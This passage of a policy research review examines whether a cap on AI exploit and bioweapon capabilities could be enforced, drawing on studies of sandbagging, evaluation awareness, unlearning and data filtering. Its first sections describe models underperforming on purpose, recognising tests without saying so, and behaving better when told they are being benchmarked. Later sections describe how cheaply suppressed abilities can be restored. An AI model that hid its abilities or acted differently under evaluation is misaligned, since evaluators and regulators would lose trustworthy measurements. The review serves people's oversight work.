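Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring particular letters, choosing E or F for 58% of its answers whatever the question. On physics questions where the correct answer was E, it scored 33 points higher than when it was answering honestly. Qwen and Phi were able to avoid correct answers, because their scores fell as low as 2.4% when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option. They apparently did not take "underperform" to mean finding the right answer and choosing another.

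A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested whether Llama favoured E and F because the wrong answers there were more tempting. Cacioli moved the options to different letters, and Llama's overall preference for E and F barely changed. It scored 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. A tester could look for this lopsided pattern. On individual questions, however, the model stuck to the same letter only 37% of the time, below the threshold set in advance for confirming the explanation. The pattern also comes from one small model under one instruction. Cacioli points out that a more sophisticated model could avoid correct answers by their content and leave no such pattern, so the method may be least effective on sophisticated models, where detection matters most.

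### Knowing that it is a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it has some cue for when to do so. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, would be enough, and leading models now have a lot of it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

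Models can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. In AISI's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so a tester who read only the outputs would have thought that awareness was falling.

Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internals. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit reported in the Mythos 5.2 system card, investigators with interpretability tools found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these figures and criticises the card for giving little idea of the direction or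 size of the effect on behaviour.

None of these figures measures underperformance, because a model could recognise every test and still do its best. To establish sandbagging, a tester needs evidence that the model would have scored higher if it had not recognised the test.

The direct experiments so far concern behaviour, not dangerous abilities. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective or a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

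peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a large effect from one added line, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single, rather obvious trap. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with that of Hsu and Arnesen.

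If models respond mainly to what they think a test is for, they might fail tests of dangerous abilities on purpose. A model tested on whether it can build a weapon might infer that the well-behaved response is to fail, unlike in a test of honesty, where the well-behaved response also scores well. This is speculation, since these experiments didn't test it, but a tester could check fairly easily by presenting the same exploit tasks as a dangerous-capability evaluation, as routine work for a security team and as a programming contest. The scores should be about the same if the model isn't responding to the test's apparent purpose.

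Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". It lists as limitations of that argument that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. The company treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat and concludes that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from it. These judgements are about misaligned models in general, so a regulator enforcing a ceiling on exploits would still need to check the exploit scores.

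Written reasoning may be the best place to catch a model that fails on purpose without being told to, but it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What permission to train changes

An evaluator who lacks permission to train a model can still establish a breach of the ceiling, since a working exploit counts however the model behaves elsewhere. A score far below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge. But an ordinary low score with clean transcripts shows only that the model did not display the ability under test conditions. Cedar would easily have met that standard. Odd outputs or high probe readings are a reason to ask for permission to train, but after the mistakes with Baobab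 and Yew, they shouldn't be treated as proof.

An evaluator who is allowed to train the model can train it on correct demonstrations of the forbidden task and test it again. If the score stays below the limit, the evidence that the model can't do the task is much stronger, though a model that resists training could still be hiding the ability. The demonstrations have to cover the forbidden task itself, or a model that hides one narrow skill, as Oak did, will still score below the limit.

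Training a model on correct demonstrations is practical for exploits, because researchers can write solutions to old, patched flaws. It is much harder for novel biological weapons, because correct demonstrations should not exist. The evaluator has to train on a proxy task and hope that the improvement carries over. For Oak, training on other tasks did not carry over at all.

Who does the training also matters. A developer that trained its model to fail could run the second test badly and report another low score. If the developer is suspected of causing the low scores, an outsider has to do the training or watch it closely, which requires far more access than sending the model questions.

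## Whether one ability can be held down while the rest rise

A ceiling on software exploits is useful only if somebody can build a model that stays under it while still improving at programming, mathematics and office work. If abilities always rise together, the ceiling will limit every other ability too.

### Shared skills and missing knowledge

Some people expect abilities to rise together because different tasks use the same skills. To build an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what a program holds in memory, make a guess, test it and recover when the guess is wrong. Fixing an ordinary bug takes the same skills, so a developer that improves them for paying customers also improves them for attackers. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to build exploits, and called the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning,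 and autonomy" (quoted in harshitrathod, 2026).

The opposite view is that one ability can be held down, because models learn from examples. A gifted mathematician who has never studied virology can't say which step of a laboratory protocol usually fails, since nobody can deduce that from first principles. If a dangerous ability depends on facts or practice of this kind, a developer could leave them out of training and get a model that is strong everywhere else.

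The two views can both be right, but about different abilities. The evidence comes from statistics on many models' test scores and from a few models whose developer deliberately held something back.

### How closely test scores move together

Researchers have borrowed a method from intelligence testing to measure how closely abilities are linked. They take a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a small number of factors that would account for the differences between models. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single factor accounts for most of the differences. Psychologists call the equivalent factor in people *g*.

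In models, this factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% in a recent set of leading models. There, the factor carried as much variation as 9.5 separate benchmarks would, and no second factor explained more than would be expected from random data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as the usual figure for people.

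*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies with different results on whether a single factor underlies test scores. One found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. The other found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But those three were correlated, and the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size. Scores may therefore move together partly because bigger models do better at nearly everything. If so, a sample that mixes small and large models will show a strong general factor.

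A correlation this strong still leaves some room for one ability to lag. If *g* is a model's general ability and λ is the benchmark's correlation with it, then

score = λ × *g* + √(1 − λ²) × *e*

where *e* is everything specific to that benchmark, and all three quantities are in standard deviations from the average model. The lowest λ in the study of 156 models was just above 0.76. Suppose a model is two standard deviations above average in general ability. If scores follow a bell curve, it has about a 1% chance of being average or worse on a benchmark with a λ of 0.76. At a λ of 0.9, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. A model that is excellent overall and mediocre at one thing is therefore very unlikely to turn up by accident.

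These studies can't show whether a developer could hold one ability down on purpose, because they describe models whose developers mostly wanted every score to rise. Pupils' marks in French and chemistry also tend to rise together, but a school that stopped teaching chemistry would soon have pupils who were good at French and knew no chemistry. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover general knowledge, mathematics, science questions and short programs, and none of them tests anything like writing an exploit.

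*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* contains one apparent exception. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The paper suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent, but that is probably too strong, because some correlations in that comparison may rest on as few as five models. HumanEval was also one of the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure, and that figure is possible only if HumanEval's correlation with the general factor was at least 0.7.

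### What Anthropic held back

A better test would compare two models of about the same general ability, one of them without the relevant training. Anthropic's 2026 models allow a comparison fairly close to this.

Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber abilities of Opus 4.7 during training. Anthropic released the model in April with marked gains in software engineering. Bathgate could not recall another developer trying to weaken one of its own leading models. At first, the result seemed to be what a ceiling requires. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi summarised the model as better than Opus 4.6 overall and similar to it on cyber tasks.

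Other figures are less encouraging. harshitrathod reports that Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws. A later comparison that cozypet quotes gives Opus 4.7 73.1%. Either the ability rose despite Anthropic's efforts or the test setup changed. Cheng and colleagues also had models try to steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Opus 4.7 broke one contract that no other model except Mythos Preview could break. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much its efforts achieved without knowing what Opus 4.7 would have scored with normal training.

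Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training the next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 (released in May) and Opus 5 (released in July), on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks, which the company attributes to the model's greater general ability.

Anthropic compared both with Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, with the safeguards switched off. On the company's index of general ability, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 161.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. If a single general factor determined every ability, the two should also have been about equal at building exploits.

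They were not. The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 Opus 5 had covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | What it counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench | Average number of the 16 abilities shown | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
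| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench | Full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that gave a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench | Attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives a model a way to feed input into an open-source program, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The test covers about 830 of these entry points, from 228 projects. A model gets partial credit for causing a crash that reveals a memory error, and full marks only for taking over the program's execution. The Firefox 147 test supplies a collection of known crashes, and the model must turn one into an attack that copies a secret file. It gets five attempts at each of 50 crash categories. In CyScenarioBench, from the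 security firm Irregular, a model must carry out a whole operation in stages against a simulated network with monitoring and staff.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short at completing attacks. This pattern holds within each of the three tests that count both partial and complete success, so differences between the tests can't fully explain it.

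A plausible explanation is that finding flaws is close to what Anthropic was already training Opus 5 to do. In one of the company's examples, Opus 5 traced a bug in a popular open-source package manager to its root cause and fixed a case that the community's own patch had missed. A model that can do this will also notice many bugs that happen to be security flaws. But ordinary programmers almost never have to turn a memory error into control of a program despite its defences, so training on everyday software gives a model much less practice at that.

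The ability to write exploits probably depends more on practice than on information. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped develop ExploitBench, had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique, so a developer could not have prevented Mythos Preview's exploit by removing a description of it from the training data.

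Whatever the reason for the gap, leaving out the training did not come close to enforcing a ceiling. If a rule had allowed at most five full exploits on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 would have passed, but its successor two months later would have reached almost twenty times the limit.

### Other explanations for the gap

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, puts Opus 5's shortfall down partly to the avoided training, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents it as deliberate. The comparison can't establish that, because the models differ in too many other ways. Opus and Mythos are separate classes of model, and the public version of Mythos 5 costs twice as much to use as Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mythos 5 may have had cyber training, or it may simply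 be a bigger model that copes better with long tasks. Mythos Preview reached the same kind of ability without explicit training for it.

Another possible explanation is that Opus 5 is generally worse at pursuing long, uncertain projects. It would then do well at finding flaws and badly at completing attacks, even if Anthropic had treated cyber tasks like any others. Two other results suggest this. Opus 5 got stuck checking its work in Anthropic's protein-design experiment, and it did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures of an RNA design task when both had earlier attempts to build on. Its low score on CyScenarioBench, the test that depends most on coordinating many stages, fits this explanation as well as it fits the one about training.

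Some of the numbers are also weaker evidence than they appear. The OSS-Fuzz totals of 4 and 13 full exploits are so small that two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The 99% figure for finding flaws may be too high. Both models found something in about four targets out of five, and if the remaining targets are much harder, Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws without scoring much higher.

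Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, because weaker exploit-building supported lighter filters on Opus 5 than on the public version of Mythos 5. It did use the ExploitBench developers' own software, without a scaffold designed to raise scores. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of Opus 5, judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured networks.

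A controlled experiment would train three versions of one base model, one with cyber tasks, one without them, and one with an active effort to reduce cyber ability. Testers would then compare the three on exploits and on everything else. Only a developer can afford to do this with a leading model. Anthropic may already have part of this comparison if it kept an unweakened version of Opus 4.7 from its experiments.

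### How long the gap lasted

On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Three weeks later, it released Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's report. General ability also rose, with Opus 5.5 performing at the level of the public version of Mythos 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

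If Anthropic again left cyber tasks out of training, growth in general ability alone closed the gap within two months. If it put them back, the release shows only that a company can stop holding an ability down whenever it likes. A regulator would have to worry about both possibilities.

Cheaper models are gaining cyber skills too. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 was not optimised for cyber tasks and that whatever skill it had probably came from its general abilities. The model built no full exploits on ExploitBench. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that by late September Anthropic was releasing its successor with cyber safeguards that no earlier Sonnet had carried. Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on a programming test. Leaving out cyber training therefore seems to delay cyber ability by one or two generations.

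### Biology

Biology looks more promising for the view that missing knowledge leaves real gaps, because more of it consists of facts that a model can't work out. Questions about virology with images test this kind of knowledge. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on them, above Mythos 5 at 0.56 and well above Opus 4.8 at 0.47. So the model that trailed Mythos 5 at exploits was slightly ahead of it in virology, which a single general factor would not predict. (The difference of 0.03 is small, and Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model for biological research.)

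A developer could try to limit this knowledge by filtering it out of the training data, but the model might then look up what it was missing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to answer questions about biological threats, part of the improvement came from better use of a web browser. A ceiling that relies on missing knowledge therefore has to be tested while the model has web access.

Other dangerous abilities in biology depend much less on knowing biology. Anthropic uses several tests as early signs that a model can design new biological agents. In one, the model gets a set of RNA sequences and their scores from an experiment, without being told what the experiment was. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning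 in biology. Opus 5's average was better than three-quarters of them on both parts, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at predicting the scores of the top sequences. Doing well depends on analysing data and building a good statistical model, so removing every virology paper from an AI's training data would probably make little difference.

A second test from Dyno mixes the two kinds of ability. Models had to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble properly. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to carry gene therapies into cells. In one version, the models could use only what they already knew, and Opus 5 predicted better than a specialised model trained on protein sequences. This version depends partly on knowledge of the virus that a developer might be able to remove. In other versions, the models could train their own predictor on public data, some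 of it misleading. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 in two of these because it corrected for the misleading data more consistently, a skill that analysts in any field need.

Helping someone make biological weapons therefore involves several abilities, so a developer could not hold it down as a single ability. A ceiling on help with known weapons is more likely to work than a ceiling on designing new agents, to the extent that novices lack specific practical knowledge, because designing new agents overlaps heavily with data analysis and machine learning.

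### What holding an ability down costs

How much useful ability a ceiling removes depends on which part of the task it covers. A ceiling on finding flaws would remove a lot, because it would cover much of ordinary debugging. Anthropic's filters on Opus 5 let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, on the grounds that developers need to do so to write secure software. The filters still block the same search in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available, because attackers do that more often than defenders. A filter can distinguish between those two requests, but the skills are so similar that it would be hard to train a model to lose one and keep the other.

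Far fewer people need to build full exploits. They include penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and researchers who have to show that a flaw is serious before a vendor will fix it. Anthropic lets them apply to have some of its filters removed. Under a strict ceiling, removing filters wouldn't help because the model would lack the ability, so they would have to build exploits without it or use a competitor's model.

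Suppressing a model's ability to write exploits could do more harm by weakening related abilities than by hindering legitimate security work. Suppose legitimate exploit work is worth one unit a year and ordinary programming is worth 200. If suppressing exploits makes the model 2% less useful for programming, the loss is four units, four times the value of the legitimate exploit work. A regulator that counted only the loss to security researchers would then badly underestimate the total.

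Giving up the whole model means losing even more. Under the imagined limit of five exploits, Anthropic would have had to keep selling Opus 4.8 in July, and customers would have gone without a successor that scored more than twice as high on one software engineering benchmark. Bathgate suggests that a company might instead offer specialised models, such as one that is excellent at operating a computer but poor at writing code. That would suit customers who don't need programming, but most of the people who pay for these models' strongest abilities are programmers.

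Limiting specialised biology would directly affect fewer people, but some of them do very valuable work. Vaccine and gene-therapy researchers also want help with how viruses assemble, infect cells and escape the immune system. If a developer can remove only the practical details of growing and handling dangerous pathogens, most biologists will hardly notice, but broader removal would do more harm to medical research. Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science tests. It gained 10.2 percentage points on an internal organic chemistry benchmark, which includes tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from spectroscopy data. A ceiling on designing new biological agents would put such gains at risk because it would have to restrict the general skills behind them.

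## Whether suppressed abilities come back

A developer that suppresses an ability during training must also keep it suppressed after release, which is hardest for an open-weight model. Tamper resistance is how much further training is needed to restore an ability that a developer removed or withheld. Without tamper resistance, a ceiling on an open-weight model lasts only until someone retrains the model.

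### Three ways to withhold an ability

Unlearning starts with a trained model that has the ability. The developer collects texts on the unwanted subject, called the forget set, and trains the model to do worse on them while preserving its performance on other texts. Some methods directly lower the probability of the correct answers. Others redirect the internal activity that the unwanted texts produce, so that later parts of the network can't use it.

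In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 500 training steps to redirect the activity of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological and cyber weapons. The model's score fell from 54% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58% to 56%. From these scores alone, a tester would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

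Filtering removes the unwanted texts before pretraining, so the model never trains on them. The model can still learn some of the subject from texts the filter missed or from neighbouring fields. Active suppression also trains the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to be worse at predicting some of the removed texts.

Only unlearning can be applied to a finished model. If a regulator finds a breach shortly before release, the developer can either try unlearning, which is cheap, or repeat all of pretraining with a better filter.

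### Recovery from five examples

Dang and colleagues then trained their unlearned models on five texts from the forget set. In one variant, unlearning had cut the biology score from 64% to 27%, and training on five biology texts raised it back to 59%. Training on five cybersecurity texts instead raised it to 58%. The researchers had unlearned both subjects together, so the same mechanism was probably hiding both, and disturbing it exposed both. Three other variants, which redirected the activity differently, recovered to only 25%, 29% and 45% after the five biology texts. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge.

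Five texts can't contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so most of the recovered ability must already have been in the weights. Some of it may not have been knowledge of biology, though. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same questions, so the further training may partly have restored the model's ability to guess answers from cues such as length.

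Facts about celebrities make a cleaner test, because nobody can work out one celebrity's nationality from another's. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made two small models forget such facts until they answered none of the test questions correctly. They then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and asked about the rest. With the least durable unlearning method, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to 68%. They also tried retraining on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to the forgotten facts. This raised accuracy to 64% in the worst case, but for most methods accuracy stayed at or below a third, about what guessing would give.

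In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of retraining data. Retraining on the forgotten texts restored performance fastest, while related or unrelated texts restored it more slowly. They also classified forgetting by whether further training reverses it and whether it damages the rest of the model. A developer under a ceiling needs forgetting that is permanent and does no other damage, and Xu and colleagues found only one case that seemed to qualify.

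A low score after unlearning is a poor guide to how long an ability will stay suppressed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods that looked best before further training allowed the most suppressed ability to return after it. A regulator that chose between two unlearned models by their test scores could easily approve the one with less durable suppression.

Newer methods do better in their inventors' tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retrained unlearned models on 60 biology examples. This raised accuracy to 63% in models unlearned with a standard method and to 36% in those unlearned with the new one. But such results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to undo the unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that some slowed relearning under certain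 training settings, but none prevented it once the testers had tried enough settings. Hossain (2026), in *TamperBench*, reached a similar conclusion about current defences after testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

### Hidden or deleted

Fast recovery suggests that unlearning hides knowledge rather than deleting it. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each neuron, or small unit of the network, raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. The neurons that raised it largely kept their influence, which they should have lost if unlearning had deleted the knowledge. The bigger change was that other neurons now lowered the probability. Any later training that weakens their effect makes the answer more likely again.

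Yang and colleagues then designed an unlearning method that limits the growth of this opposition. After the models were retrained on a tenth of the facts, accuracy on the rest was 15% in one model and 5% in the other. This supports their explanation, since limiting the opposition also made the forgetting last longer.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied five published unlearning methods to a small model that had learned to recite one sentence. The methods changed what the model wrote, but a probe of its internal activity still identified the memorised sentence every time. The probe detects a sign that the model has memorised something, which isn't necessarily the stored passage itself. In another small model, removing that sign barely affected the recitation. The probe therefore shows that unlearning left a trace, but retraining experiments are still needed to show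 that the knowledge is recoverable.

Rupa and Andy also describe how an auditor could misread such a probe. Some training reverses the signal, so the probe labels nearly every passage wrongly and its accuracy falls far below chance. A probe that is reliably wrong still distinguishes the passages, so an auditor would be mistaken to take its low accuracy as proof of deletion.

Hiding an ability in a hosted model might be enough if no prompt can bring it back. But some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and even harmless fine-tuning can partly restore the ability.

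### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never read about a subject would be harder to retrain. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 biology papers and removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This strict filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a trained classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed, and it took less than 1% of the total computation. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters.

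The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times as much as the best unlearning methods withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology. Those tests might miss some effects of removing one document in twelve, and the models were weak for their size, so filtering might harm a leading model more.

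The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding an unlearning method made them fail even then. However, no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

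How much this weakens a ceiling depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A model that can combine 20 papers into a plan would add more. A company that hosts its model could use the weakness by filtering the training data and giving only trusted users a library of the missing texts.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Building exploits depends more on practice than on documents, so filtering is probably poorly suited to suppressing it.

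### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing, if the attacker already has suitable texts.

Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Before any retraining, the filter was quite selective. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Developers can therefore hold one ability down while a closely related one rises, at least in this kind of model. (Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses.)

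Further training on the proteins the filter had removed restored the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. This training also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would hardly deter an attacker.

Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral sequences took three to six times as much computation as restoring that of a model about a fifth as big. If the computation needed kept rising in proportion to size, undoing such a filter on a 700-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000. That estimate is a long extrapolation from a different kind of model, but it is far below the million dollars of computing that OpenAI assumed an attacker might have when it tested gpt-oss.

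Even the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may partly reflect how they tested it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed the same filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same. After 293 steps of further training, the changed model answered 69% of the training questions correctly, the same as the unfiltered model, while the filtered model without the change reached 59%.

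The evidence from Rosati and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. On questions held out of the training, the changed model scored 54%, still below the unfiltered model's 60%, though well above the 45% it reached without the change. The runs were also far shorter than 10,000 steps. But Rosati and colleagues do prove, more generally, that showing a developer removed all the information is not enough to show that relearning will be slow. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers and still learns them in one step.

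The result of making the opposite change to the unfiltered model is more worrying for a regulator. That model then learned more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the biology text and its answers had not changed. A developer could use this change to pass a simple test of tamper resistance without removing anything.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

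They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how much text this took, in millions of tokens.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
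| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At about 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed more than 20 times as much text to regain the ability as the model with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, while the advantage of unlearning hardly changed. Suppression had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

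Two million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Training the model on that much text costs about four cents at the computing prices Maiwald and colleagues use, compared with a fifth of a cent for filtering alone. Every method in the table eventually failed. The largest model is also very small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in bigger models or holds for dangerous subjects.

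The figures for filtering alone also look inconsistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted recovery for 305 million tokens rather than 0.1 million. The two studies used different models and filters, but much of the difference probably comes from what they counted as recovery. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. Those predictions can improve quickly as the model picks up the papers' style and vocabulary. On medical questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one after a much longer training run.

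A model can know very little about a subject and still learn it fast. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also tested on medicine and found that filtering individual tokens made their largest models learn it 7,000 times more slowly. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a model with the same kind of filter caught up after 230,000 tokens.

### Putting a price on tamper resistance

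Since no current method makes removal permanent, a ceiling on open-weight models would have to specify how expensive restoring the ability must be. With invented figures, such a rule might read:

> A team of three engineers with $50,000 of computing, three months and all publicly available data must be unable to train the published model past the limit.

This rule requires the model to stay below the limit even after further training, so nobody has to settle whether the developer deleted the ability or hid it. The limit still has to name a task, because the amount of training needed to bring an ability back can differ by a factor of thousands depending on what counts as recovery.

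Tokens and training steps are easy to count but make poor units for the rule. An attacker who can afford 100 steps can usually afford 10,000, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Money is better because it can cover everything the attacker needs:

cost of restoring an ability = computing + data + skilled work

Data may be the largest part of an attack's cost. Making the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Data about real weapons might be even harder to get, because few people have the expertise to write it.

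Suppose computing costs an attacker $50, data $50,000 and skilled work $20,000, for a total of about $70,000. Halving the price of computing saves the attacker $25. If someone publishes a suitable dataset, the total falls to about $20,000, and if someone also publishes easy-to-use training software, it falls to $50. Once anyone publishes a retrained model, everyone else can get the ability for the cost of downloading it.

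The effort needed to restore a suppressed ability can therefore drop suddenly, as it also does when someone finds a new attack. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models in August 2025, and 14 months later Rosati and colleagues had a way to remove much of the models' measured resistance with little effort. A test of tamper resistance measures only the effort required by the easiest attack the testers found.

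Keeping data scarce would help keep suppressed abilities hard to restore. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues against open access for a narrow subset of new biological data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. It cites Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Further training on human viruses improved its predictions about them. Restrictions on new data can't do much about sequences that are already public. Undoing the filter on the protein models took so few resources because the sequences it needed were public.

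### Leaks between models

Instead of finding or writing the missing data, an attacker can also get it from another AI model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker open model on a guarded model's harmless outputs can close about 40% of the gap in dangerous ability between the open model and an unrestricted leading one.

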